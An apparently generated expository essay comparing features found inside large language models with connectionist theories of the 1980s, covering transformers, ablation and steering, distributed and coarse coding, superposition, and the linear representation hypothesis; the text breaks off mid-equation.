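# Learned features in large language models and the connectionist theories of mind that preceded them

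## Background: what is inside a language model, and what connectionists claimed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. Engineers write the training procedure, which sets the billions of numbers that determine the network's predictions, but nobody writes down what any of those numbers means. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what the quantities inside the network represent and how they combine to produce an answer.

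Connectionism, a research programme at its height in the 1980s, modelled thought as activity in networks of simple connected units. Connectionists had firm views about what such networks would contain, but they had only very small networks to test those views on. Language models are far larger and handle real language, and researchers can record every number in them.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

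Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 blocks. The last step, the unembedding, turns the final vector at a position into a score for every possible next token.

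Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step through block $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

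leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer. Follow the equations back to the first block and the stream at any depth turns out to be the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added since. That makes it possible to ask what one particular layer contributed. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely additive stream like this is very unusual among neural networks.

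If all the model's blocks were removed, the token's vector would go straight to the unembedding, and the model could at best guess the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything else a language model does comes from the two kinds of layer in those blocks.

Attention moves information from one position to another. To continue "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats" with "runs" rather than "run", a model's computation at "cats" must use the fact that the subject, several words back, is singular. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. It then adds the result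 to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the values determine what information is moved, so a researcher can study the two separately. A head's vectors often have 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

The MLP layer works at each position on its own. In its standard form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

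Each row of $W_1$ takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ then transforms that sum; in the original design, it sets negative values to zero. The result is the activation of one hidden unit, called a "neuron" in the study of language models. The neuron adds the matching column of $W_2$ to the stream, scaled by its activation. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so by Elhage and colleagues' count, the first half of a 50-layer model has a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Their analysis went furthest on small models without MLP layers, an omission they called a major weakness. Newer models use gated MLPs, or many alternative MLPs of which only a few run at a time, but the outline is the same.

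Much of the later argument depends on the difference between weights and activations. The weights are the entries of matrices such as $W_1$ and $W_2$. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each text.

### Why raw activations are unreadable, and three ways to work with them

Anyone who has a model's files can print every activation, but the numbers have no labels. For a model with a stream of 10,000 dimensions and 50 blocks, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 500 million numbers in the stream alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as "long lists of numbers" that even the company that trained the model cannot easily decode. Researchers have built tools that help, but people still need training to interpret their output.

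The volume of numbers is probably a smaller difficulty than the arbitrariness of the stream's coordinates, since computers handle volume well. If someone rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, as Elhage and colleagues note, but the numbers in the stream would all be different. So there is no reason to expect the 4,071st entry of the stream to mean anything. A direction, which is a fixed vector in the space and can involve all the coordinates at once, may carry meaning. The neurons' coordinates are less arbitrary, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation there would change the computation. But many neurons respond to several things that have no evident connection. Interpreting the numbers therefore requires deciding which combinations of them to read, and interpretability researchers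 still have not agreed on which ones.

Once a researcher has a candidate, whether a neuron, a direction or a whole attention head, they can do three basic things with it.

The first way to study a neuron or direction is to read it, which means recording its value on many texts and seeing when the value is high. For a direction $d$, the value is the dot product $d^\top h$, which measures how far the activation vector $h$ points along $d$. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and barely at all elsewhere. Such a reading shows only a correlation, since the activations could contain the information without any later layer using it.

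Ablation goes further. The researcher switches the component off, or fixes it at its average or some other reference value, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the damage:

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

Here $S$ is the component, $\tilde h_S$ is its reference value, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the text, and $M$ is a score for the behaviour. If fixing the "blue" neuron at its average spoils the model's predictions about blue things and little else, the neuron mattered for those predictions. Barez and colleagues recommend two checks. The first is to ablate randomly chosen components of the same size for comparison, since almost any ablation worsens performance a little. The second is to set everything outside $S$ to its reference value and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Even so, a small drop in the score does not prove that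 a component was unused, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its loss. The choice of reference value also matters. Zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal use, in which case some of the damage occurs because the next layer receives unusual input.

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, and observes what the model writes. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. This shows that the direction can influence refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

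### Connectionism

In the decades before 1986, most psychologists and AI researchers thought the mind worked something like a computer program. It held symbols, combined them into sentence-like structures, and transformed those structures by rules. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton granted that this approach had brought real advances, but objected that people are best at exactly the tasks where many weak hints must be combined to settle a question. For example, the grammar of "I saw the sheep grazing in the field" and "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" allows the same two readings of each, and readers have to use what they know about sheep and canyons to work out who is grazing and who is flying. A serial program has to work through such hints one after another, and brain cells are too slow for that. So they proposed a large number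 of simple units that work at the same time, each exciting or inhibiting others through connections of varying strength.

Their essay opens the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the two-volume work that Rumelhart and McClelland put together with colleagues in San Diego and elsewhere, and that became the movement's standard text. The ideas were decades old. Donald Hebb had suggested in 1949 that connections strengthen between cells that are active together, and Frank Rosenblatt had built learning networks around 1960. Interest then fell away, partly because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how much some simple networks could not compute. It returned in the 1980s, when, according to *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind* (2014), cognitive psychologists, neuroscientists and computational scientists converged on the same kind of model.

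A toy example from McClelland and colleagues' essay shows what was new about it. Four units register the sight of an object and four register its smell, and every sight unit connects to every smell unit, which makes sixteen connections. Let the sight of a rose be the pattern $a = (1, -1, -1, 1)$ and its smell some other pattern $b$ of ones and minus ones. Set the connection from sight unit $j$ to smell unit $i$ to $w_{ij} = \tfrac14\, b_i a_j$. When the rose comes into view, smell unit $i$ receives

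$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j = \tfrac14\, b_i\,(1+1+1+1) = b_i,$$

which is the smell of the rose. Blank out one of the four sight units and the same smell comes back at three-quarters strength. Now work out the connections for a steak, whose sight pattern is $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$, and add them to the sixteen numbers already there. Multiply the two sight patterns entry by entry and the products sum to zero, so the rose draws nothing from the steak's share of the connections, and the steak nothing from the rose's. Both memories work, although neither has a place of its own.

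A network can learn those connections from repeated exposure to the patterns, so nobody needs to set them by hand. It can do this with a form of Hebb's rule that changes each connection in proportion to the product of the activations of the two units it joins. This simple rule fails when the patterns resemble one another, and connectionists moved on to better ones. The most widely used was backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the desired output and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Developers still train language models this way, with the token that came next in the text as the desired output.

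Jeffrey Elman trained networks on that task in 1991, with a vocabulary of 23 words. His network had to handle sentences like the one about the man and the dogs. It had no attention, so it had to carry the singular subject forward in its hidden units, word by word. The most disputed model, though, was one that Rumelhart and McClelland trained to form the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs and then added "-ed" to verbs it had not been trained on, as if it were following a rule, though it contained none. During training it made errors like "camed", as small children do.

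Classicists, who defended the symbolic view, were not persuaded. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out in 1988 that the past-tense model got some new regular verbs wrong. In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that networks do not explain why. Connectionists also disagreed among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Connectionism* distinguishes radicals, who wanted to drop symbols from the science of mind altogether, from those who thought that the brain's network implements a symbol processor.

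The success of language models does not settle the dispute between connectionists and those who think the mind works by processing symbols. Engineers can build a network that copies a computer's circuits, and a trained network might have developed something like a symbol processor by itself, so good performance is compatible with either view. Deciding between them requires looking inside the network. Networks in the 1980s usually had only one or two hidden layers, so there was little to examine, but today's have dozens or more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that connectionist techniques are now everywhere, though few people still call themselves connectionists.

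Six claims from the older literature are definite enough to hold up against what researchers find in language models:

- Concepts are distributed patterns, each spread over many units, with each unit taking part in many concepts.
- Networks learn useful microfeatures unaided, which is to say that from examples alone they come to encode properties, often finer than everyday concepts, that nobody specified.
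- Vectors can hold structure, because a network can bind each element to its role and so keep "John loves Mary" distinct from "Mary loves John", as Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990.
- Knowledge lies in the connections, which re-create a pattern when something calls for it, and there is no stored copy of the pattern to fetch.
- Beliefs are not separate items in a network, according to the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, who argued that some networks do their work with no part that could correspond to any one belief.
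- A limited workspace broadcasts a few selected contents to the rest of the mind, an idea that the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s to explain consciousness, outside connectionism proper.

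## Distributed representation: units that share the work and features that are shared

The simplest way to store concepts in a network is to give each one its own unit, such as one for chimpanzees and another for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. They recommended distributed patterns instead, in which many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Mental images and sentence structures would still have separate modules, with patterns distributed within each module rather than across the whole brain.

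Much of their case rested on generalisation. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a little more likely that gorillas do too. If a network represents the two animals with similar patterns of activity, changing the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern. In a network with one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another process to transfer the knowledge.

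The network can also correct itself if part of the pattern is the same for all apes and the rest differs between species. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the link between onions and the shared part, while the liking for onions stays linked to the part specific to chimpanzees.

A distributed scheme also makes new concepts easier to add. A local scheme has to find a spare unit that already has suitable connections, and such a unit may be very unlikely to exist. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed scheme needs no spare unit, because small changes to many connections can make a new pattern stable.

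### Three ways to store sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a set of small examples to show what lies between a local code and a distributed one. Olah (2023) reuses them in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from Anthropic with the same title as the 1986 chapter. The examples use four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen kinds of object, and neurons that are either on or off.

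To represent four shapes in four colours, a local code needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs 8, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a red circle turns on two of them. A dense code needs only 4, because four on-off neurons have $2^4 = 16$ patterns, and each object can be arbitrarily assigned its own pattern.

The codes that use fewer neurons become ambiguous when there are two objects. With a red circle and a blue square in view, the local code has two neurons on, and each identifies one object. The compositional code has "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" on, but a blue circle and a red square would produce the same pattern. Of the 120 possible pairs of different objects, 72 share their pattern with another pair. Only pairs with a colour or a shape in common have a unique pattern. Hinton and his co-authors described the same problem for two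 dots on a plane, where one group of units encodes horizontal position and another vertical position, and called it the binding problem. In the dense code, all sixteen patterns already stand for single objects, so no pattern is left for a pair. If the red circle is 1100 and the blue square is 0011, the two together produce 1111, which might be the pattern for a yellow triangle.

The codes also differ in what a later neuron can get out of them. Suppose that it adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and that it should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With the local code this is easy, as it is for any other selection of objects. With the compositional code it is impossible. Write $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$ for the weights from "black", "white", "circle" and "triangle". Firing in the right cases requires

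$$b + c > \theta, \qquad w + t > \theta,$$

while staying silent in the others requires

$$b + t \le \theta, \qquad w + c \le \theta.$$

The first two conditions add up to $b+c+w+t > 2\theta$ and the last two to $b+c+w+t \le 2\theta$, so no weights will do.

A code that is far from fully local can fix this problem. Hinton and colleagues considered a network that must accept "wig" and "leg" but reject "weg" and "lig". Units for single letters fail for the reason just given, but units for the pairs "wi" and "le" are enough, so the network doesn't need a unit for every word. With the dense code, a later neuron usually can't even pick out everything red.

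The local code cannot express similarity. A red circle and a red square share no neuron, so nothing the network learns about one carries over to the other. Olah warns that this can mislead anyone who looks for features with a probe, which is a weighted sum trained to detect some property. A probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up the four neurons for red objects, although nothing in the code stands for red.

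### Coarse coding

Distributed codes can also be more precise than local ones, even when every unit responds to a broad region. Hinton and his co-authors called this result surprising. Suppose 100 on-off units are used to locate a dot in a square. A local scheme assigns each unit one cell of a ten-by-ten grid, so a dot moving straight across the square produces 10 different codes. In a distributed scheme, each unit could instead respond to a circle whose radius is a fifth of the square's side, with the centres scattered at random. A line across the middle then cuts about 40 of the circles, and the code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves one. Allowing for circles that overhang the border, the dot produces close to 70 codes.

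One active unit narrows down the dot's position very little, but the whole set of active units narrows it down a lot. In a space of $k$ dimensions, the number $a$ of positions that the code can distinguish along a line grows as

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $r$ the radius of their zones. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to specify, so doubling the radius makes the code for it $2^5 = 32$ times as accurate.

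Coarse coding fails when there are many dots, because each circle then contains several and the pattern no longer determines where they are. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be about as wide as the spacing between dots that are present together. So the method works only when features are sparse, meaning few of the possible ones are present at once. Neighbouring dots also activate similar sets of units, so they tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network. This helps in spatial tasks but is a problem if two neighbours need quite different responses.

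### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that ranking Thorpe's codes from least to most distributed conflates two strategies, composition and superposition. Composition represents an object through independent features that other objects share, as when one neuron for red responds to every red thing. Superposition gives unrelated items overlapping patterns, so that there can be more items than neurons. Olah sets aside a trivial third sense, in which a code looks distributed only because its directions don't line up with the neurons. He attributes good generalisation to composition and the capacity to hold more features than neurons to superposition, although people often credit distributed representations with both. He also argues that more of one strategy means less of the other.

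A group of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ can't be larger than $m$. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so there can be $2^m$ of them. Most realistic cases lie in between. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 patterns, which is enough for 20 features that combine freely, 184 if at most three are ever active together, 1,447 if at most two are, and more than a million if they only occur one at a time. Sparsity therefore allows a network to use both strategies at once. Thorpe described a mixed code of this kind, in which neurons A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square.

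The counting argument sets an upper limit on what the neurons could store, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers could read the features back. Olah notes that retrieving items from a dense code takes a nonlinearity. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes experiments on very small networks that support this. The networks stored extra features only when the features were sparse and the network had a nonlinear step. Otherwise they kept the most important features and dropped the rest.

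The assumption that neurons are either on or off also matters. Activations in a language model are continuous, and Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a single number with unlimited precision could hold any amount of information. The real limit must come from noise and from what later layers can extract. The two strategies probably still compete when activations are continuous, but the exact figures no longer hold.

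Olah made no claim to novelty, and he was not the first to find the old vocabulary wanting. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had already complained that the two terms describe neural codes poorly. Both strategies are in fact present in the 1986 chapter, without separate names. The apes are a case of composition. Superposition appears in a passage about reading, where the task is to get from a word's spelling to its meaning through a middle layer whose units each respond to a whole set of words, such as all the four-letter words with a certain beginning. Each unit supports every fragment of meaning that belongs to any word in its set, and a fragment becomes active only if all the active units support it. A fragment that does not belong to the word gets through with probability

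$$f = \big(1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\big)^{u},$$

where $w$ is the number of words in each unit's set, $u$ is the number of units that each word activates, and $p$ is the proportion of words whose meaning includes the fragment. Take $w = 80$ and $u = 40$, which means half as many units as words. If a fragment belongs to one word in a hundred, $f$ is about 4 in 100 billion. If it belongs to one word in ten, $f$ is 99%. The same units go from almost faultless to useless because the meanings have become less sparse.

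They also trained a small network of this type, with 20 three-letter words, 20 middle units and meanings chosen at random. It reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing a middle unit usually caused a few more errors on several words without wiping out any one of them. With a unit missing, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. The authors compared these substitutions to deep dyslexia, in which a person with brain damage may see PEACH and say "apricot".

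Adding noise to the connections cut the network's accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining it on most of the words also improved its performance on the words left out, even though their meanings were unrelated. Every connection had helped to store every word, so repairing the connections for some words repaired them for the others. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover this way.

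### Hinton's family trees

In all these examples, someone chose the patterns, or at least the meanings, in advance. With random patterns, which were common in research at the time, a network would not generalise usefully, because similar things would not have similar patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wanted a network to find suitable patterns by itself.

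He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships (father, wife, aunt, nephew and so on) yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce everyone who fitted. For example, Colin has two aunts, so it had to produce both.

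The network's input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. Hinton chose this local code because it makes all people equally similar and does not indicate who is English or who is old. The person units fed into a group of only 6 units, and the relationship units fed into another 6. Both groups fed into a central layer of 12 units, which fed into a layer of 6 and then into 24 output units, one for each person. Backpropagation set the weights over 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, and Hinton held back the other four.

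The interesting part is the group of 6 units through which all information about the first person had to pass. Hinton read off what they had come to encode from the weights on their connections:

- Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians.
- Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one.
- Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person came from.

These properties are not stated in the training facts. The network learned them because they make the facts easier to predict. For example, a person's husband or wife belongs to the same generation, so a unit that encodes generation helps predict every fact about spouses. Hinton called this kind of regularity a micro-inference. None of the 6 units for people encoded sex, because words like "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer and make the first person's sex redundant. One of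 the 6 units for relationships only predicted the sex of the answer.

Most of the person units did not encode nationality, so each English person had almost the same pattern as their Italian counterpart. What the network learned about one family therefore applied to the other. Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting weights, and it got all four held-out facts right in one run and three in the other. Simple association could not have produced these results, because the people in the test questions had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct ones. Because the two families shared patterns, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the wrong family in every test case.

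Eight test answers are a small sample. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation famous, reports the same experiment but includes only the run in which all four answers were correct. The hidden units are better evidence than the score because they show why the network generalised. In Olah's terms, this is a clear case of composition. The network could represent 24 people with 6 units because the people shared properties, so it did not have to superimpose unrelated people.

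### Smolensky's subsymbols

Hinton and his co-authors used the word "microfeature" for what a single unit stands for. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, built a general theory on the idea. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) is about intuition, by which he meant nearly everything people do without consciously following rules, such as speaking fluently or seeing how to solve a physics problem. The symbolic tradition held that intuition runs on unconscious rules about the same concepts people use when they reason aloud. Smolensky proposed that each such concept is a distributed pattern, and that a single unit stands for something finer than a concept. He called the activities of these units subsymbols.

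He argued that a theory needs complexity either in the meanings of its elements or in the operations on them. Symbolic models have simple meanings, roughly those of words, and allow very complicated operations on them. A unit in a network can do little more than add up its inputs and transform the sum, so its meaning has to be more complicated than a word's. If units stood for words and connections for how closely the words are associated, the network could perhaps explain how quickly people name things, but it could not answer questions or judge grammar.

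Smolensky also made the stronger claim that exact laws of intuition exist only at the level of units, and that any description in terms of everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. If some symbolic program does describe the network exactly, then the network merely implements that program. He accepted that this would be a real defeat for the research programme.

The evidence that units are finer than concepts was thin in 1988. Smolensky's example was the past-tense model, in which "go" is a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". These features are not everyday concepts, but Rumelhart and McClelland had adapted them from existing linguistic theory, and the network had not discovered them. Hinton's family-tree network did discover its own features, but the ones he described were nationality, generation and branch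 of the family, all of which people have ordinary words for. Smolensky wrote that there was not yet a general answer to what the units represent, and he hoped that analysing trained hidden units would supply one.

### Features shared across languages and media

If a network composes its representations from features, it should reuse each feature wherever it applies, as Hinton's network reused its generation feature for both families. Language models are a harder test of this, because the same thing can appear in texts that look nothing alike.

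The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a monthly series of preliminary notes, describes a feature for eyes in the model Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. The feature activates on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a smiley face made of keyboard characters (ASCII art), and on the eyes of one drawn in SVG, a format that describes pictures as code for circles and paths. The researchers had removed every comment that might have identified the drawings.

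The feature's response to a character depends on what comes before it. An @ sign does not activate the feature alone, but does when the lines before it have begun to outline a head. In SVG code, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the file, the activation disappeared, because the model reads from start to finish and nothing before the eyes suggested a face. In a drawing of a dog, after the researchers moved the curve for the mouth away from the eyes in the code, a "mouth" feature mistakenly activated most on the dog's red collar.

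The researchers then steered a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it drew a face modelled on a simple SVG smiley. Subtracting a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and subtracting less of it produced a straight mouth. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears and whiskers. They had found these features in ordinary sentences about smiles and cats, so the changes to the drawing are good evidence that the model uses the same features for prose and drawings. They are weaker evidence about the "eye" feature. Steering worked better with features that promote a particular output than with features that respond to the input. The researchers also looked specifically for features that work across media, and did not measure what proportion of all features do.

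This result supports Smolensky's view only in part. The model represents the everyday concept "eye" with a direction across many units, much as he expected concepts to be patterns. But researchers can name that direction and use it to predict roughly what the model will draw, so descriptions at the level of concepts are quite useful. Nothing in these experiments suggests that such descriptions are complete and exact, and it remains unclear whether they ever could be.

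The natural way to measure how much a model shares between languages is to count the features that a text and its translation both activate. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied this overlap, and two of the company's researchers later noticed in the results that it grows with the length of the text. They thought it likely that the model builds up a fuller representation as the text goes on, but they wanted to rule out stray activations as the cause. The September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes how they compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The last sentences usually shared more features than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer. Both results fit the researchers' guess, and they suggest that much of what the model builds up is common to the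 two languages.

A study from 2026 seems to point in the opposite direction. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons and dictionary features associated with a particular language, in four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They then converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages to the Latin alphabet with transliteration software and searched again. If a unit encoded Hindi as such, the change of alphabet should have made no difference. But the two sets of units had little in common:

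$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

was typically below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical sets and 0 no unit in common. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. The romanised text did not activate the units for English either. Shuffling the words of each sentence, by contrast, left many of the units in place, so they seem to depend more on what the words look like than on grammar.

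The larger models translated romanised text fairly well, yet their units were just as divided by script, so the division was not simply due to an inability to read romanised text. The units also affect what a model writes. Verma and colleagues found some neurons only with Hindi in its native script. When they fixed these neurons at their average values for English, the smallest model drifted into fluent English.

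The study conflicts with the "eye" feature less than it seems to, because of how it selected units. The researchers measured how often each unit was active in each language and kept those whose activity was concentrated in one. This step would have excluded a feature that responds to eyes in every language. Verma and colleagues accept that language-neutral components exist alongside the ones they studied. They also found that the minority of units common to both scripts carried the most information about a language's ancestry, grammar and sounds. Their results do count against the idea that a model has one general feature for "this is Hindi", whichever script the text is in. At least in models of this size, the features that identify a language are mostly tied to its script, even if many of the features for a text's subject are not.

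## What a feature is: properties, directions and curved shapes

Calling a feature "a property that a model represents" leaves open which properties count and what it takes to represent one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without fully committing to any.

The broadest definition of a feature is any function of the input. This is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify as easily as "cat". A narrower definition includes only properties that people can recognise. It fits the well-known examples, but it would exclude anything a model discovers before people do, such as some chemical structure that helps the program AlphaFold predict how proteins fold. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Vision models, for example, consistently develop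 neurons that detect curves. Elhage and colleagues admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because a large enough network may not exist.

In practice, many researchers call a direction in activation space a feature. Researchers who run ablation and steering experiments usually want a feature to be a variable that the model's later layers use. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, look for features that cannot be split into simpler ones.

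The differences matter even in a tiny network. In Thorpe's local code, for example, a probe can detect "red" by adding up four of the sixteen neurons, but Olah held that nothing in the code stands for red. This leaves open whether "red" is a feature of the code.

- If a feature is any property that people recognise and a probe can read, it is.
- If a feature is a direction, it is again, because the sum of four neurons is a direction.
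- If a feature has to be a variable the network uses, the answer depends on the next layer. Some later neuron might add up the same four neurons. If every later neuron responds to a single object, the probe has found something that plays no part in the computation.
- If a feature is what a large enough network would give a neuron, this network cannot settle the matter. It has no neuron for red, but a larger one might.
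- If a feature is something that cannot be split, "red" fails. With one object in view, no two of the sixteen neurons are ever active together, so the code splits into sixteen features, one for each coloured shape.

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, which is a much weaker claim than that the model uses it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

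Most work on language models assumes that features are directions and that a model combines them by addition. In the form that Elhage and colleagues gave it, this linear representation hypothesis describes the activation vector on a text $t$ as a weighted sum:

$$h(t) = \sum_i x_i(t)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, and $x_i(t)$ is how strongly the feature is active. The strength can depend on the text in a very complicated way, but the step from the strengths to the vector has to be linear. Researchers usually also assume that almost all the strengths are zero on any given text, which allows a model to have more features than dimensions if their directions overlap a little.

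The idea that features are directions owes much to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to single words. In a famous result from 2013, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". The way networks are built is also a reason to expect directions. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step. Features stored in other formats would generally take several layers to extract.

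Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) made the hypothesis more precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They proved that one formal version of it corresponds to reading a concept with a linear probe, and another to steering the model with that concept. They unified the two versions using an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that differs from the ordinary one. In experiments on LLaMA-2, they found concepts that behave this way.

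None of this shows how much of a model the formula covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for this is now good. The strong form is that all or nearly all of them are, so that the model's whole computation consists of directions acting on one another.

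### Smith's case against the strong form

Smith criticizes a research plan that would list all of a model's features, check whether any are dangerous, and conclude from the list that the model is safe. The plan requires both the strong form and what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. He isn't sure anyone would defend the two assumptions together if asked, but he thinks a good deal of research implicitly assumes both.

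His first premise is that examples cannot establish the strong form. Researchers have found many directions that stand for something, but they found them by looking for directions.

He also doubts that the world comes divided into simple concepts. "Dog", for example, could be a simple concept or a compound of the breeds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might learn nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape. With enough capacity, it could learn one for every example in its training data, so a longer list of features need not mean a better understanding of the model.

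Smith also argues that some directions may not represent anything in the text. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to work, but the counter doesn't describe anything in the input or output. A model could have internal variables like that. Researchers usually interpret features by looking at the texts on which they are active, which would reveal very little about these variables.

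The last premise comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must explicitly represent everything it can be said to know. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. Something still has to choose the move on the mental board, and if that takes another picture, the explanation never ends. At some point there must be machinery that produces legal moves without an inner statement of the rules. Smith's other example is the chess program AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations. If it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep came out better, there may be no place in the system that records the reason. A complete list of features could then miss things the safety plan is meant to find, such as a goal, because a system can pursue a goal without representing it, as bacteria do with reproduction.

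The disagreement affects how many features researchers expect to find. In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah noted that a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops there. He took this to suggest that there are at least a hundred times as many features. Smith objects that this follows only if a model must have a direction for each thing it knows. The knowledge could instead lie in the weights, as connectionists believed. In their 1986 example, sixteen connections produced the pattern for a rose's smell from the pattern for its appearance, and no unit stood for the fact that roses smell that way.

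AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, and Smith would be "fairly surprised" to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The best reply to Smith is that each layer of a transformer passes its results to later layers as a vector in the residual stream, which they read through weighted sums. A long computation therefore has to leave its intermediate results in a form that weighted sums can extract. A commenter on Smith's post added that directions are most likely where a network combines several things and also has to make a decision about one of them, because a flat decision boundary has a single direction perpendicular to it.

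This is a decent argument that most of what the activations carry is close to linear. It doesn't support the assumption that people can understand each item, or show that knowledge in the weights consists of features. So Smith makes a good case against the safety plan and a weaker one against the linear picture of activations. Experiments can't yet settle whether the strong form is true. Another commenter observed that the results might look the same if it were false as if it were true but many features made no sense to people. Smith agreed that it is hard to test in isolation.

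### Days of the week in a circle

The weighted sum contains a more specific assumption, that each feature has only one dimension. Engels and colleagues set out to find exceptions. They allowed a feature to be a vector $f$ with several coordinates and asked whether some rotation and shift would divide it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are really separate features. This happens if the parts are statistically independent,

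$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

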